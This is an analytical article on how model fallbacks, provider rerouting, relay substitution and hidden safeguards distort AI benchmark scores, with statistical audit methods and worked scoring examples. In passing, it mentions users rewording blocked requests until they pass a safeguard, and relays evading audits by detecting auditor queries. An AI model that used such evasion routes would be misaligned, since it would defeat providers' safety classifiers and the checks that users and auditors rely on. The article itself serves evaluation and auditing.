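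When the API returns a refusal because the fallback model was overloaded or over its rate limit, it adds a `recommended_model` field naming the model to retry. Saving this field lets the evaluator separate refusals that depended on the provider's load from those that depended on the request.

An agent may also start subagents to work on parts of a task. When a subagent gets a refusal, only that subagent switches to the fallback model, including in Claude Code. The main agent's log could therefore list only Fable 5 even if Opus did the decisive piece of work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code exports usage metrics and individual events through separate channels, so an evaluator who uses it as a harness should collect both and check in the rehearsal that a switch appears in at least one of them.

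If the evaluator uses a language model to grade the answers, the grader can fall back too. Inspect's total for each run covers the agent, its subagents and the scorers, grouped by the requested and serving models. If Fable 5 is both the model being tested and the grader, a switch during grading looks the same in that total as a switch during the task. The evaluator then has to check the individual model calls to tell them apart, which can be avoided by using a different model as the grader.

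Finally, Inspect ignores the `fallback_models` option, with a warning, on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, and for batch jobs, in which the evaluator submits many requests together. The results would show no fallbacks, and the blocked tasks would usually score zero, so a careless reader could think a weaker model had completed the whole evaluation without any requests being blocked. Counting errors wouldn't reveal refusals in batches, because refused requests come back marked "succeeded", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The evaluator has to check each response's stop reason and keep the warnings with the results.

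### The GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting

In February 2026, some people who had chosen one OpenAI model got answers from another. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's launch post, mentioned only that the safeguards might affect developers who did cybersecurity work.

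A week later, a paying Codex user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News forum thread, that the tool had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response. Nothing in the post suggests the user had seen a notice.

The user's log fits the explanation in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users. Automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. The checks applied to accounts, and flagged users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. However, according to a follow-up in the Hacker News thread, the rerouting returned despite verification. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice of rerouting. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex products within days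 and said API request logs showed which model had responded.

OpenAI acknowledged on the same page that it might flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity. A bug reportedly caused some of the mistaken flags, although the page doesn't mention one. Mistakes were also likely because OpenAI had tuned its monitor to miss as little as possible. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37.1% of the flagged user prompts and 24.1% of the flagged model responses belonged to the risky categories. Those figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but a cybersecurity benchmark contains many similar borderline requests.

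OpenAI then changed the Codex software. *Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model* made the program compare the model name reported by the server with the one requested, and warn the user once per turn if they differed. *Feat: add model reroute notification* added a structured record of the original model, the new model, the reason and the turn affected. OpenAI's developers made this second change on February 17, according to the history of *codex-protocol*, the part of the code that contains it. At that point "high-risk cyber activity" was the only possible reason, but the developers intended the notification to cover others later, such as capacity planning.

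An evaluator who tested GPT-5.3-Codex from a flagged account in those weeks and saved only the requested model's name could have published GPT-5.2's score as GPT-5.3-Codex's. Because the checks applied to accounts, running a cybersecurity benchmark could also have changed which model answered a mathematics benchmark on the same account the next day. Running the cybersecurity tasks last would reduce that risk.

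OpenAI's current API documentation describes errors and suspended access instead of rerouting. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, the API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`, and OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. The whole organisation can lose access unless it sends a separate identifier for each of its users. OpenAI can also block single requests from organisations whose data it doesn't retain, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. An error is easier to notice than a change of model, but a harness that counts errors as failed tasks will still lower the score.

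Delays may also lower a model's benchmark score. When an account has made many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may run extra checks on all its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever their subject, according to OpenAI's help page. If these checks slow responses, a benchmark with a strict time limit could record more failures. If someone accepts the optional retry on a less capable model, the answer comes from GPT-5.6 Luna. Evaluators should log the time and request ID of each delay and error so they can later separate the model's failures from the safeguards' effects.

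### Route receipts

Each provider names these fields differently, and many are missing. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a common format called a route receipt, a short record of how a service handled one request. The receipt would accompany the answer and could be stored with benchmark results. It would leave out the model's hidden reasoning and the provider's routing formulas.

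Every receipt would have to include:

- the version of the format, the identifiers of the receipt and the request, and the time
- whether the model name was fixed, a moving alias or a router
- whether a fallback occurred and whether a safety system intervened
- the general type of region that processed the request
- whether the answer was complete
- a list of withheld fields, with a reason for each

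Optional fields cover the requested and actual models, service tier (the priority class of the request), reasoning effort, tools, and whether the service cut the input short. Schmalbach also wants receipts to record when something, such as a fallback, did not happen. A blank field could mean either that no fallback occurred or that nobody checked.

Schmalbach surveyed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving stacks (software for hosting models) as of April 29, 2026. None documented a complete record that a customer could keep with each answer.

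| Platform | What customers or operators could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The snapshot behind an alias, a broad fallback record |
| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations | The exact model version, the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, the model its router chose | The region for each request, a trace of tool searches |
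| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Fixed and moving model names, thinking budget, routing settings | The route that served each request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices of model changes, router modes | Any route record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing settings, the fallback model used | A single combined record, a trace of tool searches |
| vLLM | Settings and logs, for whoever runs the server | A portable record for each answer |
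| SGLang | Settings and performance metrics, for whoever runs the server | A portable record for each answer |

The Anthropic row is out of date, because Anthropic added the fields for Fable 5's fallbacks in June. The survey covers only what companies had documented. Schmalbach did not send requests to the platforms to test whether their records were accurate, and did not measure how often fallbacks happened.

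The proposal comes from one independent researcher, who also maintains the specification, and its main example is a fictional company. Its requirements are too weak for benchmarking. The actual model's name is optional, and a provider may enter "unknown" or "redacted" for the fallback status, so a valid receipt could leave out what an evaluator needs. Anyone adopting the format for an evaluation should require both model names.

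A stricter format would still depend on the provider's honesty, because the provider writes the receipt and the format includes no way to check it. The same is true of Anthropic's `model` field and the name that OpenAI's server sends to Codex. These records are good evidence of switches that the provider's system has logged, but if the label may be wrong, the evaluator has to test the model's behavior.

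## Checking for changes the provider did not announce

To test whether a model's label is accurate, an evaluator sends requests to an endpoint, the web address where a provider serves the model, and compares the answers with those from a source they trust. The evaluator has to compare many answers from each source, because language models pick each word partly at random and the same model will often answer the same question differently.

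Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formalized the problem in *Model Equality Testing*. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability at the endpoint. The evaluator tests the hypothesis that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in a chosen set. If the collected answers would be very unlikely under that hypothesis, the evaluator rejects it and concludes that the endpoint serves something different from the reference model.

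### A two-sample test, step by step

In its basic form, the test by Gao and colleagues works like this:

1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia text and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten continuations per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, each up to 50 tokens long, with the same settings.
3. Take every pair of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
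4. Average these counts within the reference sample, within the endpoint sample and between the two. The distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the reference, to see how large the distance gets by chance. The endpoint fails if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

Suppose two continuations from the same source share 20 tokens on average. If continuations from different sources also share 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they share only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, and the evaluator uses the last step to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

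Counting matching positions is a crude way to compare texts, but it worked better than checking whether two answers were identical, because identical answers are rare in small samples. Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had watermarked or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision, which makes them cheaper to run). With ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%.

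They then tested four of Meta's Llama models at nine commercial providers in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Of 31 endpoints, 11 failed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would fail one or two of 31 endpoints even if all of them served those weights unchanged, so most of the 11 were probably serving something different. The test doesn't show whether the cause was quantization, a watermark, a software bug or another model. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

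The test depends on a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can get one by downloading the weights and running them. For GPT or Claude, the best reference is usually the company's own API, which is enough to check a reseller but not the company itself. An evaluator can still compare the API's current answers with answers saved a month earlier. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which version was right.

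### Honest providers also differ

Providers serving the same open-weight model choose different temperatures (how random the word choice is), repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A strict equality test will therefore fail some honest providers. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead passes an endpoint if its answers fit the claimed model under any one of a set of legitimate configurations (16 to 19 in the main experiments).

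The evaluator runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the endpoint. For token t, let s be the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), H its expected value and σ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².

Answers from the claimed model should mostly score near zero. An unusual setting shifts the scores of all the answers, so the evaluator finds the single temperature that brings their total closest to zero and recalculates the scores. With a substitute model, some individual answers still score far from zero at that temperature. The evaluator counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate configurations would plausibly produce.

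On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. TokenRhythm adapted two older methods to tolerate the same honest variation, and they had no power in the settings where it compared them. One was the test by Gao and colleagues. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ranks each API answer against answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025). But the new test detected nothing at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform and the requests resembled ordinary use.

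*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that does not need the model's weights. A relay is a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. The test repeatedly asks the relay to pick from a short list, for instance of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the most frequent picks differ between models. The auditor collects 50 answers to each of five prompts and compares their frequencies with those of 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, gives a result for each prompt, and a formula combines the five results.

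Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others, for a total of 240 pairs. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The reference answers cost up to a dollar, and each audit after that cost at most five cents.

They then kept the right model in place and changed its settings in 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger ones, such as adding a persona. A failure therefore indicates a changed configuration, and a different model is only one possible cause. That result is useful to an evaluator because benchmark scores depend on the configuration, but it would be weak evidence for accusing a relay of fraud.

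### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider that diverts a small share of requests is much harder to catch. Suppose it diverts a fraction e of them at random, and an evaluator can recognise a diverted answer with probability q. Each request then has a probability eq of exposing the substitution. The chance that all n requests fail to expose it is (1 − eq)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one recognisable answer is

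1 − (1 − eq)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs this many requests:

| Share diverted | Every diverted answer recognisable (q = 1) | Half recognisable (q = 0.5) | One in ten recognisable (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the right model never gives a suspicious-looking answer. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over 299 requests, the right model could give such an answer only about once in 6,000 requests, and few signs are that reliable. With a less reliable sign, the evaluator has to look for a small excess of suspicious answers over the normal number. In the worst case, the number of requests then grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e, so going from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as many requests instead of ten times as many.

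In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) work out both cases and use them to plan an audit called IRIS. The audit requests random digits or strings from an endpoint, because models have characteristic biases when they produce them. The auditor first collects labelled answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on them. This preparation also shows how many requests the real audit will need.

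IRIS can estimate the diverted share as well. Suppose that 2% of the claimed model's answers look suspicious, 60% of the substitute's do, and 19.4% of the endpoint's do. The estimated share is

(0.194 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.30.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS by mixing real answers from 17 commercial and open models. With 80 requests, 30% of them diverted to another model, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, and its estimates of the diverted share were off by about four percentage points. It raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases where no requests were diverted. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. A cheaper, closely related model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money, so the average probably overstates how well IRIS would detect real substitutions.

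If the substitute was missing from the auditor's collection, power fell only to 78%, but the estimated share became a lower bound. IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. As with the Llama endpoints, differences between two providers are common and don't show that either has swapped the model.

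Miao and colleagues also estimate the share of requests diverted, using simulations. With half the requests diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points after 250 requests and three after 1,000. They point out that the same calculation could check a declared fallback. If a relay's operator says that requests go to a named second model when the relay is overloaded, an auditor can estimate how often this happens without relying on the relay's logs.

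All these estimates assume that diversion does not depend on the content of the request. A dishonest relay could detect the auditor's unusual questions and send those to the real model. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues studied deliberate substitution, including attacks that used quantized models, smaller models and older versions. According to Miao and colleagues, that work showed that simple comparisons of outputs may fail because the outputs of honest services also vary. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that Cai and colleagues saw the difficulty of detecting low rates of diversion as a reason to turn to trusted hardware. Such hardware could prove which model is in use, but only if the provider installs it.

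### Paying for more reasoning than the model does

A relay can also serve the right model at the wrong reasoning effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test called SWAP, which compares a service with itself and so needs no outside reference. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a low effort. One puzzle asks for a winning move in Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps, so a program can mark the answers. If the relay secretly runs both requests at the low effort, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. If the answer to the paid-effort request is consistently better, the relay must be treating the two requests differently.

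The auditor keeps score with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fraction f of the total on the paid answer in each pair. A win multiplies the total by 1 + f, a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, and a tie leaves it unchanged. SWAP averages the result over all values of f between 0 and 1. If the relay treats both requests alike, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and certify the relay as soon as the average reaches 20. Seven straight wins give (2⁸ − 1)/8, or about 31.9. Six give only 18.1, so the two field certifications that Zhang, Zhang and Liu list as taking six pairs don't fit the rule they describe.

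The researchers found workable puzzles for 20 of 27 models. For 13 of those models, certification cost 20 cents or less each. On a relay the researchers built, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of the downgraded ones. It didn't work for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which solved about as many puzzles at low effort as at high effort. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would have cost more than $10.

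Zhang, Zhang and Liu then carried out 89 audits on seven commercial relays. SWAP certified 69 of them, and six of the seven relays failed at least once. With honest service, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 100% at high effort and 10% at low effort. It scored 1% and 2% on one relay, and 95% and 90% on another, which suggests that the second relay was using long reasoning even for low-effort requests. This raises the bill for customers who pay by the token. At one relay that did this, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at a relay that followed the setting.

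Other failures are less convincing. SWAP starts by assuming that the relay is cheating, so a failure to certify may only mean that there was too little evidence. With honest service, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95% and 67%. It scored 90% and 70% on one relay, which Zhang, Zhang and Liu labelled a downgrade, and 90% and 72% on another, which they labelled an upgrade. These two results look like chance, although both relays had clearer failures on other models.

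SWAP can also miss a smaller cut. If a provider lowers its top setting but keeps it well above the low one, the paid answer will still win often enough to pass the test. SWAP might not detect an accidental reduction like the one OpenAI made to its Extended setting in January 2026.

The audits also showed why an old reference is risky. Between October 24 and November 26, Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested Gemini 3 Flash four times through a channel they trusted, with identical settings. The gap between high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. SWAP handles this by sending both requests to the same service at nearly the same time, but a test that relies on last month's answers could lead an auditor to blame a relay for a change at the original provider.

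### Unofficial services in academic papers

Some published research probably used different models from the ones it names. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the companies don't offer them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Individuals whose identities couldn't be verified ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

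Zhang, Jiang and colleagues closely examined eight models on each of three services. They used LLMmap, a tool that asks a set of questions and matches the answers to known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model and another three differed substantially from the official version. On two of the services, the model labelled "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a check on endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labelled ones and missed 5% of substitutions. These error rates are too low to explain 11 mismatches out of 24, though any single match could be wrong. In the same check, the test by Gao and colleagues missed almost 19% of substitutions.

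Fingerprint results did not reliably predict performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37% on each service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. A lower reasoning effort or a hidden system prompt might explain the drop, and a fingerprint match wouldn't rule out either.

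In the other case, one service's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (44.61% and 42.93%), so comparing the service's GPQA score with the official one would not have revealed a problem. The gap is larger on competition mathematics, where they score 14.44% and 3.33%.

Shadow APIs also distort safety research. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official API but only about 0.67 on the shadow APIs. A researcher using a shadow API would have reported that the model was safer than it is.

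### Anthropic's serving errors in 2025

Official services can also go wrong by accident. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ (2025) also reported.

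Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A misconfigured server corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic said bugs alone had caused the problems and admitted that they had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

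The misrouted requests went to the wrong servers but apparently not to another model, so checking the model's name in the log would probably not have revealed the error. Detecting it from the answers would also have been hard. At the original error rate of 0.8%, an evaluator who could recognise one misrouted answer in ten would have needed about 3,700 requests for a 95% chance of recognising at least one.

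But misrouting 0.8% of requests can affect a large share of a benchmark's runs. If an agent makes 100 requests in each run and the errors occur at random, about 55% of runs will include at least one misrouted request. By Anthropic's count, roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. An evaluator who repeated an August benchmark in late September might have seen the score rise and concluded that the model had improved.

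### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguard against helping with frontier AI development made the model less effective on the requests it caught, without notifying the user. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback.

For evaluation, the visible fallback is much better than such a hidden safeguard, because an evaluator can count the affected tasks and decide how to score them. When the safeguard is hidden, honest users can't tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt, and a researcher may publish the weakened result as a finding about the model. Hiding it does have an advantage, since people who don't know they have triggered it can't keep rewording a request until it gets through.

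The hidden version affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, though the share could have been far higher on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Someone sampling ordinary requests would have needed nearly 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of detecting a weakened answer, even if every such answer had been recognisable. A test that asks for random digits or favourite colours would never have detected the hidden version, because those questions have nothing to do with AI development.

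To look for a change that affects only certain topics, the evaluator has to use prompts on those topics. The evaluator could borrow the paired design of SWAP and give the model the same programming problem twice, in random order, described once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather forecast. If the first version consistently gets worse answers, the service may be treating the topic differently, or the wording may make the task harder. The method needs no trusted reference, but the evaluator has to guess in advance which topics the provider might be treating differently.

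## Scoring tasks that another model answered

Evaluators use three rules for scoring runs in which a fallback model answered. They count the fallback model's answer like any other, count the run as a failure, or drop the run and average the rest. The first rule matches ICH's treatment policy strategy, and the second matches its composite strategy. The third is the kind of per-protocol analysis that ICH warns about.

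Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models on public benchmarks and its own, ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks through a computer's command line. Vals AI had set Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and they helped with 23 of the 267 runs. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 85.02% with the fallback models' answers counted and 79.03% with those runs treated as failures.

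A score of 85.02% on 267 runs is 227 passes, and 79.03% is 211, so 16 of the 23 fallback runs passed. Excluding those 23 runs leaves 211 passes out of 244, or 86.5%. The score is therefore 79.0%, 85.0% or 86.5%, depending on whether one counts the fallback runs as failures, scores them normally or excludes them.

Counting fallback runs as failures can't give a higher score than either of the other rules. Dropping them gives the highest score whenever runs without a fallback pass more often than fallback runs, as they did here (86.5% compared with 69.6%, or 16 of 23).

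The scores can differ much more when more runs involve fallbacks. On SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 runs involved a fallback. Vals AI reported a score of 22.90% (60 passes) when it counted fallback answers and 10.69% (28 passes) when it counted those runs as failures. More than half of the passes credited to Fable 5.1 came from runs that fell back to an Opus model. Dropping the fallback runs leaves 28 passes out of 67, or 41.8%, almost four times the lowest score.

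The error margin beside a score doesn't cover this difference. Vals AI gives ±2.60 points for the 22.90%, which matches the usual standard error for 262 runs. This margin estimates how much the score might vary by chance with a different sample of tasks under the same scoring rule, while changing the rule moves the score by up to 31 points.

An average over many benchmarks can hide the effect of fallbacks. The Vals Index, the company's overall score, fell only from 67.87% to 66.85% when fallback runs were scored as failures. Scores on its two legal benchmarks each fell by less than a point.

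### How evaluators scored Fable 5 in June 2026

Evaluators had first faced this choice with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it before its release and counted the fallback answers from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. Fallbacks occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

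The announcement gave only that blended score, but a fallback rate limits what the other scores could be. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. If Opus 4.8 got all of those right, counting them as failures would lower the score to 44%. If it got none right, the score would stay at 53%. Dropping those questions instead would give a score between 48% and 58%.

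Opus 4.8's result suggests a likely value within those limits. It was the next-best model, a little over 7 points behind, so it scored just under 46%. If it answered the questions it took over at that same rate, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% if those questions counted as failures and 54% if they were dropped. Fable 5 would still have led in both cases. But the flagged questions may have been easier or harder than average for Opus 4.8, and at the 44% extreme Fable 5 would have fallen behind Opus 4.8.

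Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback and said this mainly affected four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA. The company published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. Its score on the Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

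Those two GPQA scores are enough to estimate the third, Fable 5's score with the fallback questions dropped. The difference between them, 37.6% of all questions, must be questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus answered correctly. Another 6.8% of the answers in the blended test were wrong, and these could have come from either model. Fable 5's score would be 89% (55.6 / 62.4) if it gave all the wrong answers, and 100% if Opus did. Fable 5 did very well on the questions it answered, so its ninety-fourth place was a result of refusals.

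*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) was harder to score because its tasks are long and a second model can take over partway through. It has 1,490 professional tasks in 55 fields, and 150 of the tasks are public. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, some of which had taken weeks. The agent works on a virtual machine without access to the expert's reference files, and a program scores the files the agent produces. One example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires several kinds of editing.

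The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code with its automatic fallback to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. Fable 5 reportedly refused about 35% of tasks.

These figures don't fit together. If m is the share of mixed runs, the composite should be

22.8 × (1 − m) + 17.6 × m = 22.0,

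which gives m = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. If 35% of the runs had been mixed, the composite would have been 21.0%. Rounding allows a share between about 13% and 17%, so it can't explain the gap. The 35% may include refusals that didn't lead to a mixed run, or the evaluators may have calculated it on a different set of tasks.

The discrepancy matters most if fallback runs count as failures. Fable 5 would then score 19.3% if 15% of runs were mixed, but 14.8% if 35% were. Opus 4.8, its weaker predecessor, scored 15.8% in the same harness, apparently on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone, so it isn't clear whether Fable 5 would beat it under this rule.

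The evaluators also reported how other models performed on the untouched tasks, which is a useful comparison for anyone who wants to drop the rest. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 23.8% on the untouched tasks and 24.0% overall. Those tasks were about as hard as the full set, at least for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's 22.8% probably wasn't the result of an easier test.

The most extreme case is ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program's source code from its compiled version, which resembles work that attackers do. Fable 5 rejected all 200 tasks, according to Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, and a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also shows a 100% fallback rate. Counting the fallback's answers would report Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's. Counting the rejected tasks as failures would give a score of zero, and excluding them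 would leave no tasks to score. Machine Heart reported that Fable 5 still ranked first on ProgramBench, but gave no workable explanation of how. That ranking can't be evidence of Fable 5's ability at these tasks if another model answered all of them.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a fallback | Answers counted | Runs failed | Runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 9% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
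| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74% | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 | 9% | 53% | 44–53% | 48–58% |
| *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 | about 15%, from the pass rates | 22.0% | about 19.3% | 22.8% |
| ProgramBench, Fable 5 | 100% | Opus 4.8's score | 0% | None |

The ranges, all the scores with runs dropped except the 22.8%, and the 19.3% are calculations from the published figures.

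### ARC Prize's decision not to test

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a model can work out the rules of puzzles it hasn't seen. It initially published no verified score for Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize's testing policy requires every provider to agree to keep no data from the "semi-private" questions used to test leading models. If those questions leaked, a later model could train on them, and its score would no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar problems.

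Testing on the public questions would have avoided the problem, but developers may already have trained models on them. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs that the semi-private questions have leaked. Comparing Fable 5's public score with its competitors' semi-private scores would have meant comparing results from two different tests.

ARC Prize later added the missing scores, and its *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The date beside them is June 9, the day Anthropic released the model, so a reader can't tell from the table that the scores were once missing. Fable 5 still has no listed score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. ARC Prize mentioned that Anthropic's "Fable-class" models reached around 20% on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

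### The case for and against each rule

The best argument for counting the fallback's answers is that customers receive them. Counting them also keeps every task in the test, so all models face the same questions. But it can credit the wrong model, as on SRE Bench. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a better fallback, Fable 5.1's score would rise even though the model itself hadn't changed.

Blending also makes it hard to interpret comparisons between models from the same company. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 61 and Fable 5 "with fallback" a score of 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from The Batch. Opus 5 had fallbacks on fewer subjects. If about 8% of Fable 5's tasks still went to Opus 4.8, and all tasks carried equal weight, Fable 5 would have needed to score only 12.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks to close the one-point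 gap. The ranking describes the two products fairly, but it is poor evidence that Opus 5 was the more capable model.

Counting fallbacks as failures keeps Opus's answers from raising Fable's score. It also suits developers who haven't opted in to fallback, since a biologist with a harmless question gets no answer, whatever the reason for the refusal. But scoring these tasks as zero makes caution look like inability, as it did when Fable 5 placed 94th on GPQA.

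The rule can also give the named model too little credit. Vals AI describes its affected runs as "fallback-assisted", which could mean that Opus wrote everything or that it handled one flagged command in a long session. The rule scores both cases as zero. Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work in some of the 16 assisted passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Dropping the runs leaves only answers that the named model produced, but the classifier's decisions then determine which questions count toward the score. SRE Bench shrinks from 262 runs to 67, and the standard error grows from 2.6 points to about 6. A reader comparing the 41.8% with another model's score on all 262 runs could not tell how much of the difference came from the missing runs.

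An unrelated dispute shows that a change in a benchmark's tasks can look like a change in the model. BridgeBench, which tests coding and hallucination (presenting false statements as fact), reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place and its accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3%. The benchmark's developers said Anthropic had "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) the model. Computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. On the six tasks that both tests included, the scores had barely changed.

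Each scoring rule also gives providers a different incentive. If evaluators drop fallback runs, a provider can raise its score with a classifier that happens to block the hardest tasks. If they count fallbacks as failures, it can raise its score by weakening its safeguards. If they count the fallback's answers, it has a reason to improve the fallback model. This last incentive is probably the best of the three for users, except on tests of dangerous skills.

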